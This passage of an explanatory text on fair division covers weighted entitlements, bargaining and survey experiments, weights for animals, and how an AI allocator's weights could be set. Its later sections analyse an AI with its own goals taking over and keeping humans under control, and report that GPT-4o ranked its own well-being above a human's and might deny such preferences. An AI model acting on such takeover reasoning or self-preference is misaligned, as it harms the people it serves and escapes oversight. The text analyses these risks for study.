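Lotteries are harder to design when entitlements vary a lot. *On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations* (2026) explains that every party needs some chance of winning a very valuable item, but a win by a party with a tiny entitlement can reduce the others' AnyPrice shares to zero. Suppose three parties with entitlements of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 divide a house and a bicycle. The first party can always afford the cheaper item, so it can secure at least the bicycle. If the third party wins the house, only the bicycle remains, and the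 adversary who sets prices can price it at 1, which neither of the other parties can afford.

Other recent results relax the assumption that values are additive or that all items are desirable. *On the Fair Allocation to Asymmetric Agents with Binary XOS Valuations* (2026) proves that parties can all get half of their AnyPrice shares under one kind of non-additive valuation. For example, a party that could run either a dairy or a bakery might value a set of tools by how many it could use in whichever business would use more of them.

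In *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, Barman and Verma (2026) consider goods and chores together. They prove that an efficient division always exists in which each party could remove its envy of any other by adding one item to its own bundle or dropping one from it. They state that the result extends to unequal entitlements but omit the proof.

### Where the entitlements come from

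All these results take the entitlements as given. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues describe them as "publicly known and accepted" and list financial contributions, eligibility and merit as possible sources. In an inheritance, close relatives may be entitled to more than distant ones. Babaioff and colleagues add that a party may represent a population, so its entitlement could reflect that population's size.

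These sources of entitlement can conflict. If the town has 70% of the residents but the hamlets paid for all three generators, the theory can be used to divide the generators by population or by payment, but it doesn't determine which is right. Entitlements based on payment would leave out anyone who can't pay, including every animal.

Suppose a person and a hen divide ten identical bales of straw, with a spokesman choosing for the hen. If their entitlements are 0.9 and 0.1, giving the person nine bales and the hen one is proportional and free of weighted envy. If their entitlements are equal, giving each five bales meets both criteria.

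## How people weigh unequal claims in experiments and surveys

An arbitrator can use fair-division theory to honour entitlements of 0.9 and 0.1, but not to decide whether the person and the hen should have them. The arbitrator could look for guidance in how people treat unequal claims. Economists have studied this by having people bargain over real money, and by asking people with nothing at stake which division is just.

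### Lottery tickets for unequal prizes

To test scale invariance, an experimenter needs to know people's utilities, but can usually observe only the money they receive. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, solved this by having pairs bargain over lottery tickets. Each player had a personal prize. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning their prize and otherwise got nothing. If the pair didn't agree, both got nothing.

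Each player can only win or lose, so we can set the utility of winning to 1 and of losing to 0. A player's expected utility is then the fraction of tickets they hold, however cautious they are. A bigger prize changes only the unit of that player's utility scale, so Nash's solution gives each player half the tickets whether the prizes are $1 each or $1.25 and $3.75.

The players typed messages to each other from separate terminals and didn't know who their opponents were. In some pairs both players knew both prizes, and in the others each player knew only their own. The table shows player 1's share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points, using the averages in Roth and Malouf (1982), *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*.

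| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Equal expected winnings in the third game would require 75% of the tickets for player 1 and 25% for player 2, a difference of 50 percentage points. Among pairs who knew both prizes, the average difference was about two-thirds of that. Player 1 got roughly 67% of the tickets on average, for expected winnings of 84 cents, and player 2 got 33%, for expected winnings of $1.23.

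Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment tested whether scale invariance holds when people can't compare what they stand to gain. It had 46 pairs divide chips. In two of the games, each chip for player 2 used up two of player 1's, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. Nash's solution gives them 75 and 37.5, but most pairs who didn't know the cash value of each other's chips took 50 each. They were equalising whatever both of them could count. Pairs in the earlier experiment who didn't know each other's prizes had done the same with tickets, splitting them almost evenly, but in that experiment an even split happened to match Nash's solution.

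When both players knew that each chip was worth 1 cent to one of them and 3 cents to the other, their agreements also reflected the money each would get. The player whose chips were worth less got between 35 and 52 more chips on average, and 37 of the 41 efficient agreements fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. In a 1975 face-to-face experiment by Nydegger and Owen, ten pairs divided 60 chips worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each player received 40 cents.

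So scale invariance doesn't describe how people bargain. That doesn't make it a bad axiom for an arbitrator who can't compare the parties, because these players could make a comparison and did, although they compared dollars, which don't measure welfare.

The players also disliked waste. In one game, player 1 could get at most 60% of the tickets and player 2 at most 30%. Strict equality would have given each player 30% and left the rest unused. In 17 of 19 cases the players agreed on 60% and 30%, which is the leximin outcome, and only one pair chose 30% each.

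### What bargainers expect from each other

Two further experiments make it less clear that moving towards equal winnings is a sign of fairness. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes one from 1981 in which the prizes were again chips with a cash value. Some players knew how many chips their opponent could win but not what those chips were worth. They tended to split the tickets evenly, however unequal the numbers of chips, although they could have argued about this inequality just as other pairs argued about unequal dollars.

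In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) studied how bargaining agreements depended on which player knew both prizes. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. According to Roth and Schoumaker, the agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. If players with the $20 prize had valued equal winnings for their own sake, knowing both prizes themselves should have been enough for them to agree to equal winnings.

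Roth and Schoumaker suggest that people bargain according to what they expect the other side to accept. They imagine someone who has won 80% of the money in a long series of negotiations against opponents secretly working for the experimenter. A new opponent who knows this record takes a large risk by demanding more than 20%, since both get nothing if their demands are incompatible. In their own experiment, bargainers with different expectations received different payoffs. A division that people reach in this way is evidence only of what they have learned to expect.

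### The same utilities as needs, tastes and beliefs

People who judge a division between others don't have to worry about an opponent. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked applicants to the Hebrew University, mostly aged 18 to 23, how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Each applicant got one question at the end of the entrance exam and had five minutes to choose the most just of the listed divisions.

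In one version, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Neither cares about anything else in the fruit. In another version, Jones will pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a third, Jones and Smith only believe the fruits contain these amounts of the vitamin, and nobody knows the truth. The utilities are the same in all three versions. Jones gets 100 from each grapefruit, and Smith gets 50 from each fruit of either kind.

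| Jones's fruit | Smith's fruit | Utilities of Jones and Smith | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
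| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

If only utilities matter, the answer must be the same whether the numbers stand for vitamins or tastes. With a fallback of zero, the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give each person a utility of 800, while the utilitarian sum and Nash's solution give Jones all the grapefruit. Respondents overwhelmingly equalised vitamins, but when the numbers stood for tastes, the most popular answer was the division with the highest total.

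The gap widened when Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20. In the needs version, 82% of 146 people cut Jones to 4 grapefruit, so that Jones and Smith would each get 400 milligrams. Jones would have kept 8 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which only 7% chose. In the tastes version, 6% of 102 people equalised the utilities, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. Sen's objection that utilitarianism gives disabled people less seems to have wide support when the difference is medical, but far fewer people would compensate someone for liking fruit less.

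Even for needs, people were willing to equalise only up to a point. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equalising meant taking 100 milligrams from Jones for every 9.1 that Smith gained, and only 38% of 52 people still chose to do it.

The answers about beliefs are the hardest to interpret. The fruits' actual contents are the same for both men, which is a reason to give each man half of everything, as a third of respondents did. But both men would prefer the division that half the respondents chose, in which each believes he is getting 800 milligrams. Jones thinks Smith is getting only 400, so the shares are equal only if we combine two sets of beliefs that can't both be true. More than half of a group of 44 economists and economics students also chose this division, after several weeks to think about it.

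Answers to another question support Roemer's view that the names of goods matter. Jones now needs vitamin F, which is found only in grapefruit, but has to combine it with vitamin G from avocados. Smith needs only vitamin G. The possible pairs of utilities are the same as before, but only 37% of 110 people chose 800 each, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. The second outcome gives Jones all the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith, and splits the avocados evenly. People may have been dividing the fruit that both men wanted and paying less attention to the totals. One of the original five outcomes was left off the list by mistake, but only 8% had chosen it in the first needs question, so its absence probably doesn't explain the change.

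Some applicants may have thought they were solving an exam problem with a correct answer. This is less worrying because Yaari and Bar-Hillel found similar patterns in the relaxed setting of a lecture audience.

### Claims that people have earned

Jones and Smith have done nothing to earn the fruit, but in many real disputes people have prior claims, and there may no longer be enough to meet them all. Suppose A was promised 80 units and B 40, but only 100 are left. If both have a fallback of zero and linear utility, Nash's solution gives each 50, so B gets 10 more than promised and A gets 30 less. Dividing in proportion to the promises would give A 66.7 and B 33.3. The promises needn't affect the fallback or the feasible set, so a standard bargaining rule has no input for them.

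Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, ran an experiment on negotiations of this kind. The old claims strongly affected people's opening offers and concessions, how long they bargained and whether they agreed. Gächter and Riedl call such a claim a "moral property right", which influences bargaining independently of what the negotiators legally own.

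*Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland, 2011) reports a later experiment in which participants earned money by typing out a text. They were credited for each correct word at a randomly assigned high or low price. Pairs then pooled their earnings and bargained over the total. In all 15 cases where both had produced the same amount at the same price, they split the money equally. In the 97 cases where the amount or the price differed, 49% of the agreements were equal splits.

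Nearly half the agreements divided the money equally, but in a questionnaire afterwards, only 4% of the participants supported equal division when production or prices differed. One reason could be that people who reject equal shares don't agree on an alternative. In Birkeland's numerical example, one person produces 3 units at a price of 1/3 and the other produces 1 unit at a price of 3. The first deserves three-quarters of the money if effort counts, and the second deserves three-quarters if market value counts. These claims add up to 150% of the money, so half each is an obvious compromise. The bargaining procedure also favoured equal splits, because delay cost both sides the same percentage.

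Birkeland's model shows when such a compromise fails. For each unit of money at stake, a person's utility is

x − β(x − s)²,

where x is the share they get, s is the share they think is fair, and β is how much they care about fairness. No deal gives a utility of zero. If both people think they deserve three-quarters, an even split gives each of them 0.5 − β/16, which is negative when β is above 8. Any other division gives one of them even less, so two people with strong convictions would rather have nothing. Two selfish people would always find a deal.

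Someone who strongly believes they deserve more than half can get a larger share when bargaining with a selfish opponent. If one person has a β of 8 and believes they deserve three-quarters, and the other cares only about money, Nash's solution gives the first about 68% instead of 50%. A sincere belief about fairness can therefore raise a person's share just as greater bargaining power would, and convincingly pretending to hold that belief would have the same effect.

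### Sharing with someone who has no seat

In the experiments above, everyone with a claim could speak for it. By contrast, Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, had two people divide money among themselves and a third person who had no say. The two could exchange unlimited offers but couldn't talk.

Most agreements gave the third person either nothing or exactly a third. When the third person got anything, the two bargainers kept equal amounts for themselves in 94% of cases. A generous bargainer could have provided the third person's share entirely from their own portion, but almost nobody was willing to end up with less than a selfish partner. The same people could therefore share equally with the third person in one round and leave the third person with nothing in the next, depending on their bargaining partner.

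People seem more willing to make up for a selfish partner when the two don't have to reach an agreement. In an experiment by Panchanathan and colleagues that Schwaninger cites, people decided independently how much to give a third person, and 36% gave more when someone else gave less. This matters for beings that depend on others' sympathy, such as hens, because a party that cares about a hen may still drop the hen's claim if the other party won't contribute.

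### How much citizens would count animals

Few studies ask people to weigh humans against other kinds of beings. For *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, Espinosa and Treich (2025) surveyed 1,526 people online in July 2023. The sample was representative of the French population by gender and age. They asked how much weight public decisions should give to suffering in an animal, such as a cow, compared with an equal amount of suffering in a human. They took the question from Johansson-Stenman's 2018 survey of 1,072 people in Sweden.

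| Weight for the animal's suffering | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| More than for human suffering | 21.6% | 3.2% |
| Equal | 41.6% | 49.3% |
| Somewhat less | 17.6% | 30.3% |
| Much less | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Only if it makes people suffer | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| None | 3.4% | 0.8% |

In both countries, more than half of the respondents chose at least equal weight for animals, although philosophers who write about moral status often assume that most people rank animals below humans. The wording stipulates equal suffering, so the question concerns only moral status, not whether cows can suffer as much as people.

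Some respondents may not have accepted that stipulation. Espinosa and Treich find it implausible that a fifth of the French would put animals first. They suggest that some of these people wanted to express strong concern, or were thinking that animals suffer more than humans in reality. The answers also had no consequences, so a respondent who ticked "equal" might still choose to spare a child a toothache instead of a rat.

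Most people also gave different animals equal weight. For equal amounts of suffering, 88.2% would weigh a cow and a chicken equally, while 9.0% favoured the cow and 2.8% the chicken. Between a captive animal and a wild one, 79.6% chose equal weight and 16.4% favoured the captive animal, perhaps because people feel responsible for animals they keep.

Espinosa and Treich asked whether public decisions should count people's distress about an animal's suffering as well as the suffering itself, and 82.8% of respondents said yes. Economists often object that this is double counting. But the survey's example was a dog whose owner is unhappy because the dog is suffering. A respondent could count that unhappiness as the owner's own loss and still ignore external preferences, as Dworkin recommends.

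Support for equal weight didn't extend to equality among animals. Only 37.8% favoured a policy that would make the happiest animal slightly worse off and the least happy one better off, and 49% considered it neither desirable nor undesirable. These respondents seem to feel no pressure towards the large transfers to mice that worried Vallentyne. But the policy would also have raised total welfare slightly, so a utilitarian should have supported it too. Many people who endorse equal weight apparently don't apply it as either an egalitarian or a utilitarian would.

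### Popular weights and correct weights

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think answers like these are evidence about justice itself. Following Rawls, they hold that a theory of justice needs revising if its recommendations differ too much from people's moral judgements, though at some point it may be right to keep the theory and reject the judgements. If they are right, the grapefruit answers count against any rule that can't distinguish a medical need from a taste.

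This is most convincing when the people judging are impartial. The applicants had no reason to favour Jones or Smith, but everyone in the French survey belonged to one of the groups whose interests were at stake. Espinosa and Treich tried thousands of ways of analysing their data, and in 89.3% of the relevant ones, people who ate more animal products gave animal suffering significantly less weight. People who care less about animals may eat more of them, or eating them may make people care less. The survey can't separate these explanations, but the second would be a reason to trust those answers less.

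A larger sample wouldn't help, because cows can't answer questionnaires. The survey also included no questions about artificial minds, and support for equal weight might fall if respondents first had to accept that a program can suffer as much as a person.

An arbitrator who needs people's consent can still learn from such answers which proposals those people are likely to resist. A policy that gave animals no weight of their own would match the stated views of only 7% of the French respondents. The survey didn't measure how much the other 93% would pay for a different policy.

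## Setting the weights in an AI that allocates for many beings

The arbitrator who divides grain among people and hens could be an AI. If its designers built it to divide resources for others, with no preferences of its own, they would have to choose its weights. But an AI could also have goals that use up resources, which would make it a party to the bargain. If it were powerful enough, its goals would determine whether anyone else got a share.

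### Coherent extrapolated volition

A well-known proposal is that an AI arbitrator should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested this as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him. His *volition* is what he would choose if he knew the truth.

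The AI would model how each person's wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. It would also model how people would influence each other, and then act where the resulting wishes agree. The strength of a preference would count, so a strong preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak preference of 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards one particular future than to rule one out.

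Arbital's online reference entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a proposal that gives every living person equal weight, including young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI, but not animals, aliens or the dead. Equal weights don't determine the outcome by themselves, because comparing how strongly people want things requires a common scale. The entry also mentions a parliamentary model, in which people use a limited amount of influence on whatever matters most to them. This gives everyone the same amount of influence, however much they have at stake.

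Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea of giving extra weight to wise and kind people, which he thinks would disenfranchise everyone else. Someone would have to define wisdom, and programmers who used their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the wisest people aren't wise enough, the AI has to extrapolate their wishes further, and he sees no reason not to do the same for everyone.

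He also asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda if its programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He wouldn't want them to favour the people they consider wise, so he thinks he shouldn't favour his own choice of people either.

Most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of humanity cares about fairness, and that the other 80% would let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He calls this a real possibility but wouldn't adjust the process to prevent it. If programmers keep changing the process until it gives the answer they want, there is little point in asking humanity. They could still refuse to run the process, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and can only approve or reject it.

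Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the AI would also extrapolate the volition of the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, and use the result to accept or reject the plan that everyone's volition produces. After a rejection, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. This might protect the tortured minds, but it brings back unequal weights, because contributors get a veto that nobody else has and the excluded parts of people's volitions get a weight of zero.

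### Why only humans get a vote

Yudkowsky would let humanity's volition decide later whether to make chimpanzees citizens. Arbital offers three reasons not to include mammals from the start:

- People could be wrong to think that mammals matter. If they are right, they would still think so on reflection, and the AI would act accordingly.
- Extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, such as wanting to rule over other animals that suffer.
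- People who don't care about animals might find it unfair to build in protection for them. Those who do care can spend some of their own influence on it.

Arbital acknowledges that the risks of error and of strange preferences could equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors. The case for including all humans but no other mammals therefore depends on what the people involved could accept. Other mammals aren't funding the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they won't get angry if it ignores them. "Everyone alive today" is also a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating.

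On this view, people get votes because they might otherwise fight over who controls the AI, not because of their moral status. Animals get whatever care humans want them to have.

Human concern for animals might be enough to protect them. Suppose 5 people in 100 would each lose 40 points if hens stayed in cages, and the other 95 would each gain 1 point from cheaper eggs. Keeping the cages would lose 200 points and gain 95, so the AI would free the hens. If cheaper eggs were worth 3 points to each of the 95, the gain would be 285 and the AI would keep the cages. Neither calculation includes the hens' own pain. According to Arbital, most people probably wouldn't get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so a small minority that strongly objects should be able to prevent it.

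The need for agreement doesn't explain why some powerless beings get a vote, since uncontacted tribes are no more able to oppose the project than hens are. Arbital would include these tribes and small children, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems wrong and partly because they will be present in the future. Many animals will be present too, and ignoring them also seems wrong to many people.

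If power determined who gets a vote, it's hard to see why it wouldn't also determine how much each vote counts. A commenter on Arbital points out that equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter thinks that if the goal is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence to have no incentive to break the agreement.

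Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of building the first superintelligence and keeping control of it. With equal weights in a population of 8 billion, those employees would together have about a ten-millionth of the total influence, which is 80,000 times less than 1%. They might still accept equal weights if a race for control would probably ruin everyone's future. Equal weighting is also a simple rule, which makes it easier to agree on. But the commenter argues that other rules are simple too, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, counting every creature whose wishes the AI can extrapolate, or weighting people in proportion to their current influence.

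### Including every sentient being

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings. Suppose an AI extrapolated only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. After enough reflection, men might turn out to care about women as much as about themselves, but few people would think this justified leaving women out. Moret applies the same reasoning to animals and digital minds.

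How humans treat farmed animals is some evidence of what could happen to beings without a vote. Moret is most concerned about suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if people spread wildlife to other planets or ran huge numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. Digital minds are easy to copy, and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering. An AI that counted only human wishes would prevent such suffering only if enough humans cared about it.

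It isn't obvious how to extrapolate a squirrel's volition. Moret proposes that the AI improve a detailed model of the squirrel's mind, not the squirrel itself, and adds that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. But a squirrel's mind would have to change much more than a human's before it could have views about the future of the world. Those views might come mostly from how the designers chose to improve the model. It seems safer to use a squirrel's existing preferences, such as avoiding pain and hunger, than to guess what it would think after such changes.

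Predators might keep their violent preferences after extrapolation. Moret replies that their victims would have votes too, and that no desire is likely to be stronger than the desire to escape unbearable suffering. This reply is plausible if the AI measures the strength of preferences on a common scale of welfare. It is less reassuring if the AI uses a 0–1 scale, which could make a predator's desire to hunt as important as its prey's desire to live.

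An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its actions could create enormous numbers of digital minds that are very easy to satisfy. Moret proposes that the AI consult only the beings that exist when it makes a decision, and add new ones as soon as they exist. The existing beings would know this, so they would have a reason not to create minds that could outvote them.

This rule stops the AI from creating its own voters, but it doesn't stop a faction from doing so. If beings with one set of values held 60% of the influence, they might agree to create more minds with the same values and soon hold 99%. The rule also protects beings from suffering only once they exist, so a new mind could suffer briefly before the AI took its wishes into account.

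Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, since some chance of harm is worse than none. This justifies giving such a being some weight, but not necessarily full weight. An arbitrator could discount its welfare for the chance that it feels nothing, as Rethink Priorities did for animals.

Even so, Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should definitely try to build such an AI, because it could go wrong in ways that a human-centred AI wouldn't. For example, an AI designed to value digital minds might create vast numbers of them and fail to recognise their suffering. People who want only humans to have votes might also react so strongly that animals ended up worse off.

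### Twenty quadrillion ants

There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, or 2.5 million for each person. If every animal's vote counts equally, human wishes hardly matter.

How badly humans do depends on the weights. Suppose only humans and ants divide the world's resources, and everyone's welfare is the logarithm of what they receive. The weighted sum of welfare is then largest when each being's share is proportional to its weight. Ants' much smaller needs don't change this division, because with logarithmic welfare they only add a constant to each ant's welfare.

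| Basis for the weights | An ant's weight (human = 1) | Share for all humans together |
|---|---|---|
| Every animal counts equally | 1 | 0.00004% |
| Logarithm of the number of synapses | 0.57 | 0.00007% |
| Median welfare range for silkworms | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| Number of synapses | 0.000001 | 29% |
| Resource needs | 0.0000001 | 80% |

The synapse rows are based on about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) in a human and about 100 million in an ant. Taking logarithms reduces that millionfold gap to 14 against 8, which barely raises humans' share. The silkworm figure, the lowest of the Rethink Priorities medians listed earlier, leaves humans with 0.02%, twice their share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise with super-beneficiaries.

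This is a serious objection to giving each animal an equal vote, but Singer's principle doesn't require equal votes, because an ant's interests may be extremely weak. But for humans to get more than half, an ant's welfare would have to count for less than 1/2,500,000 of a human's. Nobody has measured an ant's welfare precisely enough to know whether it does.

Using the logarithm also assumes that ants always benefit from having more. If an ant needs only a ten-millionth of what a person needs, and gains nothing beyond that, satisfying every ant alive would take as many resources as 2 billion people need. That is a quarter of what all 8 billion humans need, which is a lot to give ants but still leaves plenty for people.

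The result is much worse for humans if the AI can decide which beings exist. The resources that support one person could support about ten million ants, so an AI that maximised total welfare might gradually replace people with ants, and then ants with something smaller. Weighting each being in proportion to the resources it needs removes this incentive. But this correction is arbitrary, since needing more resources doesn't make a being's pain matter more.

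A cap would protect humans more directly. For example, the AI could give all insects together 10% of the total weight, however many there are. Each insect's weight would then fall whenever another hatched, as a copy's weight falls when copies share the weight of their original. A less strict version would use the square root of a group's size, as in Chae and Moulin's rule with α at 1/2, but humans would still get only 0.06%.

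Fixed group weights also reverse the incentive to create more beings. If humans have a fixed total weight, only their average welfare matters, so a hundred very rich people could count for more than ten billion comfortable ones. An AI that controlled birth rates might therefore shrink the population. Fixed group weights seem safer when the AI has no control over how many beings exist.

Including insects would also create conflicts that no set of weights can remove. An AI that protected every beetle larva would have to stop other insects from eating it and find those insects other food. It would also have to limit births, because otherwise the protected populations would grow until they starved. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could look after every animal with a nervous system, but they are not reasons to oppose letting hens out of cages.

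### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) proposes that artificial general intelligence follow a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". He contrasts this with ordinary elections, in which 51% of voters can get everything they want. Two attempts to capture the ideal are bargaining theory and quadratic voting, which lets people buy extra votes on an issue at a rising price.

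Even someone who is sure of their own values has reasons to accept deep democracy. They probably won't control the most powerful AI, and if everyone tried to impose their own values, the resulting race could destroy much of what they all care about. Deep democracy would give every set of values, including unusual ones, some place in the future.

John also argues that deep democracy is a hedge against moral error, especially if a few things are astronomically more valuable than everything else. Suppose there are 100 equally popular value systems and only one recognises what is most valuable. Choosing a dictator at random would give that system a 1% chance of getting all the resources, while equal shares would give it 1% of them for certain. The expected amount is the same, so sharing reduces the risk but raises the expected value only if the value systems can make trades that leave each with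 more than its original share.

Such trades are easiest when a single bargain covers every issue. One person might care most about preventing wild animal suffering, and another about creating extremely happy digital minds. If neither objects to the other's goal, both can get nearly everything they want, whereas separate bargains over each issue would give them less.

The result of a Nash bargain depends heavily on the default. Suppose two groups are choosing between a nature reserve and a city, and the default is the status quo. The reserve gives them gains of 3 and 9, and the city gives them 5 and 6. The products are 27 and 30, so they build the city.

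Now suppose the default is the worst possible outcome, which is 1,000 points below the status quo for the first group but only 2 points below it for the second. The gains become 1,003 and 11 for the reserve, and 1,005 and 8 for the city. The products are 11,033 and 8,040, so they build the reserve. The first group loses its preferred plan because the default is so much worse for it than for the second group.

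Other defaults also have problems. If the default is the status quo, people who already like the world as it is can block almost any change. If it is human extinction, anyone who would welcome extinction can block almost any alternative. Giving each group its own budget is more even-handed, but every group may prefer spending its budget alone to any compromise, as in Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens.

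Letting a random person rule the world would be an especially dangerous default. A 2023 Arbital note credits Thomas Cederborg with showing why. Suppose 1% of people really want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the default is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. That is worse than nothing, so ordinary people would let the cruel 1% take all the resources in return for not hurting anyone. A rule that ignores bluffs wouldn't prevent this, because the cruel people aren't bluffing.

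Deep democracy includes every person, but designers still have to decide whether children, future people or conscious programs count as persons. Animals would depend on the people who care about them. Ordinary trade already lets people exchange what they value less for what they value more, without a central AI. But trade gives the most influence to the rich, so somebody would still have to decide how to distribute wealth.

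### An AI that needs nobody's agreement

All these proposals assume that the AI will do what its designers intend. If it had its own goals and could take everything without a fight, humans couldn't withhold anything from it, and it would have no bargaining reason to leave them anything.

Humans would have some bargaining power if fighting a takeover would destroy some of the resources. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, a fight would destroy 10 of them, and the AI would certainly win. Without a deal, the AI would get 90 units and humans would get 0, so Nash's solution gives humans 5. If humans had a 1% chance of winning, they would get 5.9. Their share would disappear as the AI became able to win quickly and without damage.

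Humans might therefore want to make an agreement while they still have something to offer. But Binmore's objection to Gauthier applies too, since a promise is reliable only if keeping it remains in the AI's interest. An AI that became much stronger after the agreement could take back what it had given up, unless it had bound itself in advance.

An AI could still leave humans something because it cared about them slightly, perhaps from having learned from human writing. Humans might not need much. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could use nearly all of the Sun's light elsewhere without reducing the amount that reaches the Earth.

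The small-weight formula estimates how much humans could get from an AI that cares about them only slightly. Suppose the AI gives human welfare a weight w of one millionth and its own goals a weight of 1, and both have the same diminishing returns. Humans then get about w^(1/γ) of the sunlight.

| Returns | Humans' share of the Sun's light | Compared with what the Earth receives now |
|---|---|---|
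| Linear (γ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 1/2 | One trillionth | 0.2% |
| γ = 1 | One millionth | 2,200 times as much |
| γ = 2 | One thousandth | 2.2 million times as much |

Depending on γ, the same slight concern for humans could therefore leave them to freeze or make them very rich. For Earth to keep the sunlight it gets now, the weight on humans would have to be at least 1 in 47,000 if γ is 1/2, but only about 1 in 2.2 billion if γ is 1.

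An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have linear returns from its own goal, but it might still care whether humanity survived. Sparing the Earth's sunlight would reduce its paperclips by one part in 2.2 billion. It would do so if it valued humanity's survival more than those paperclips, so even a tiny amount of concern could be enough.

But sunlight might be the smallest part of what the AI would lose by leaving humans alive. The Earth's material could be useful early on, and humans could build a rival AI. If there was a one-in-a-million chance that this rival would take everything, the AI's expected loss would be over 2,000 times as large as the loss of sunlight. The AI might reduce this risk with fewer resources by keeping humans alive but under strict control.

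How humans fare also depends on what the AI cares about. An AI that cared slightly about happy minds in general could give all the resources it sets aside for others to super-beneficiaries instead of humans. One that cared only about preserving the human species might keep a few hundred people in a laboratory. Humans' treatment of hens is also discouraging, since most people say that animal suffering matters, yet farmers still keep hens in cages because treating them better costs money.

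### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Designers may also give an AI weights without meaning to. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to infer the values of language models by repeatedly asking each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then fitting utilities that predicted its answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

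To compare lives, they used outcomes consisting of different numbers of people from different countries. For each country X, they fitted a curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

where N is the number of lives and a_X and b_X are constants that fit the model's answers. An exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that has the same utility as one life from another. For example, suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, one life from the first country has the same utility as ten from the second.

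Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both far above American lives. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of certain humans. The model might deny having such preferences if asked directly.

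These are implied weights, so they don't establish that the model ranks people by importance. A model told that doctors saved 100 patients in a poor country might infer that healthcare there had improved and prefer that outcome for this reason, in which case it would be comparing states of the world rather than the worth of two groups of patients. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker with a reworded question.

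The answer options also affect the results. If a model has to choose between two groups that it considers equally important, a slight tendency, such as favouring poorer countries, can decide every answer. When GPT-4o could choose a neutral option, it consistently valued human lives equally regardless of nationality. The forced choices may therefore show how it breaks ties rather than how many American lives it would sacrifice for one Japanese life.

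The curves also assume that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of people saved, so saving 1,000 people instead of 100 adds only as much utility as saving 10 instead of 1. This may fit a model's answers well, but small differences in those answers can become large differences in numbers of lives. If the Japanese curve were just 0.7 higher than the American one, with a = 1 for both, the exchange rate would be two American lives for one Japanese life.

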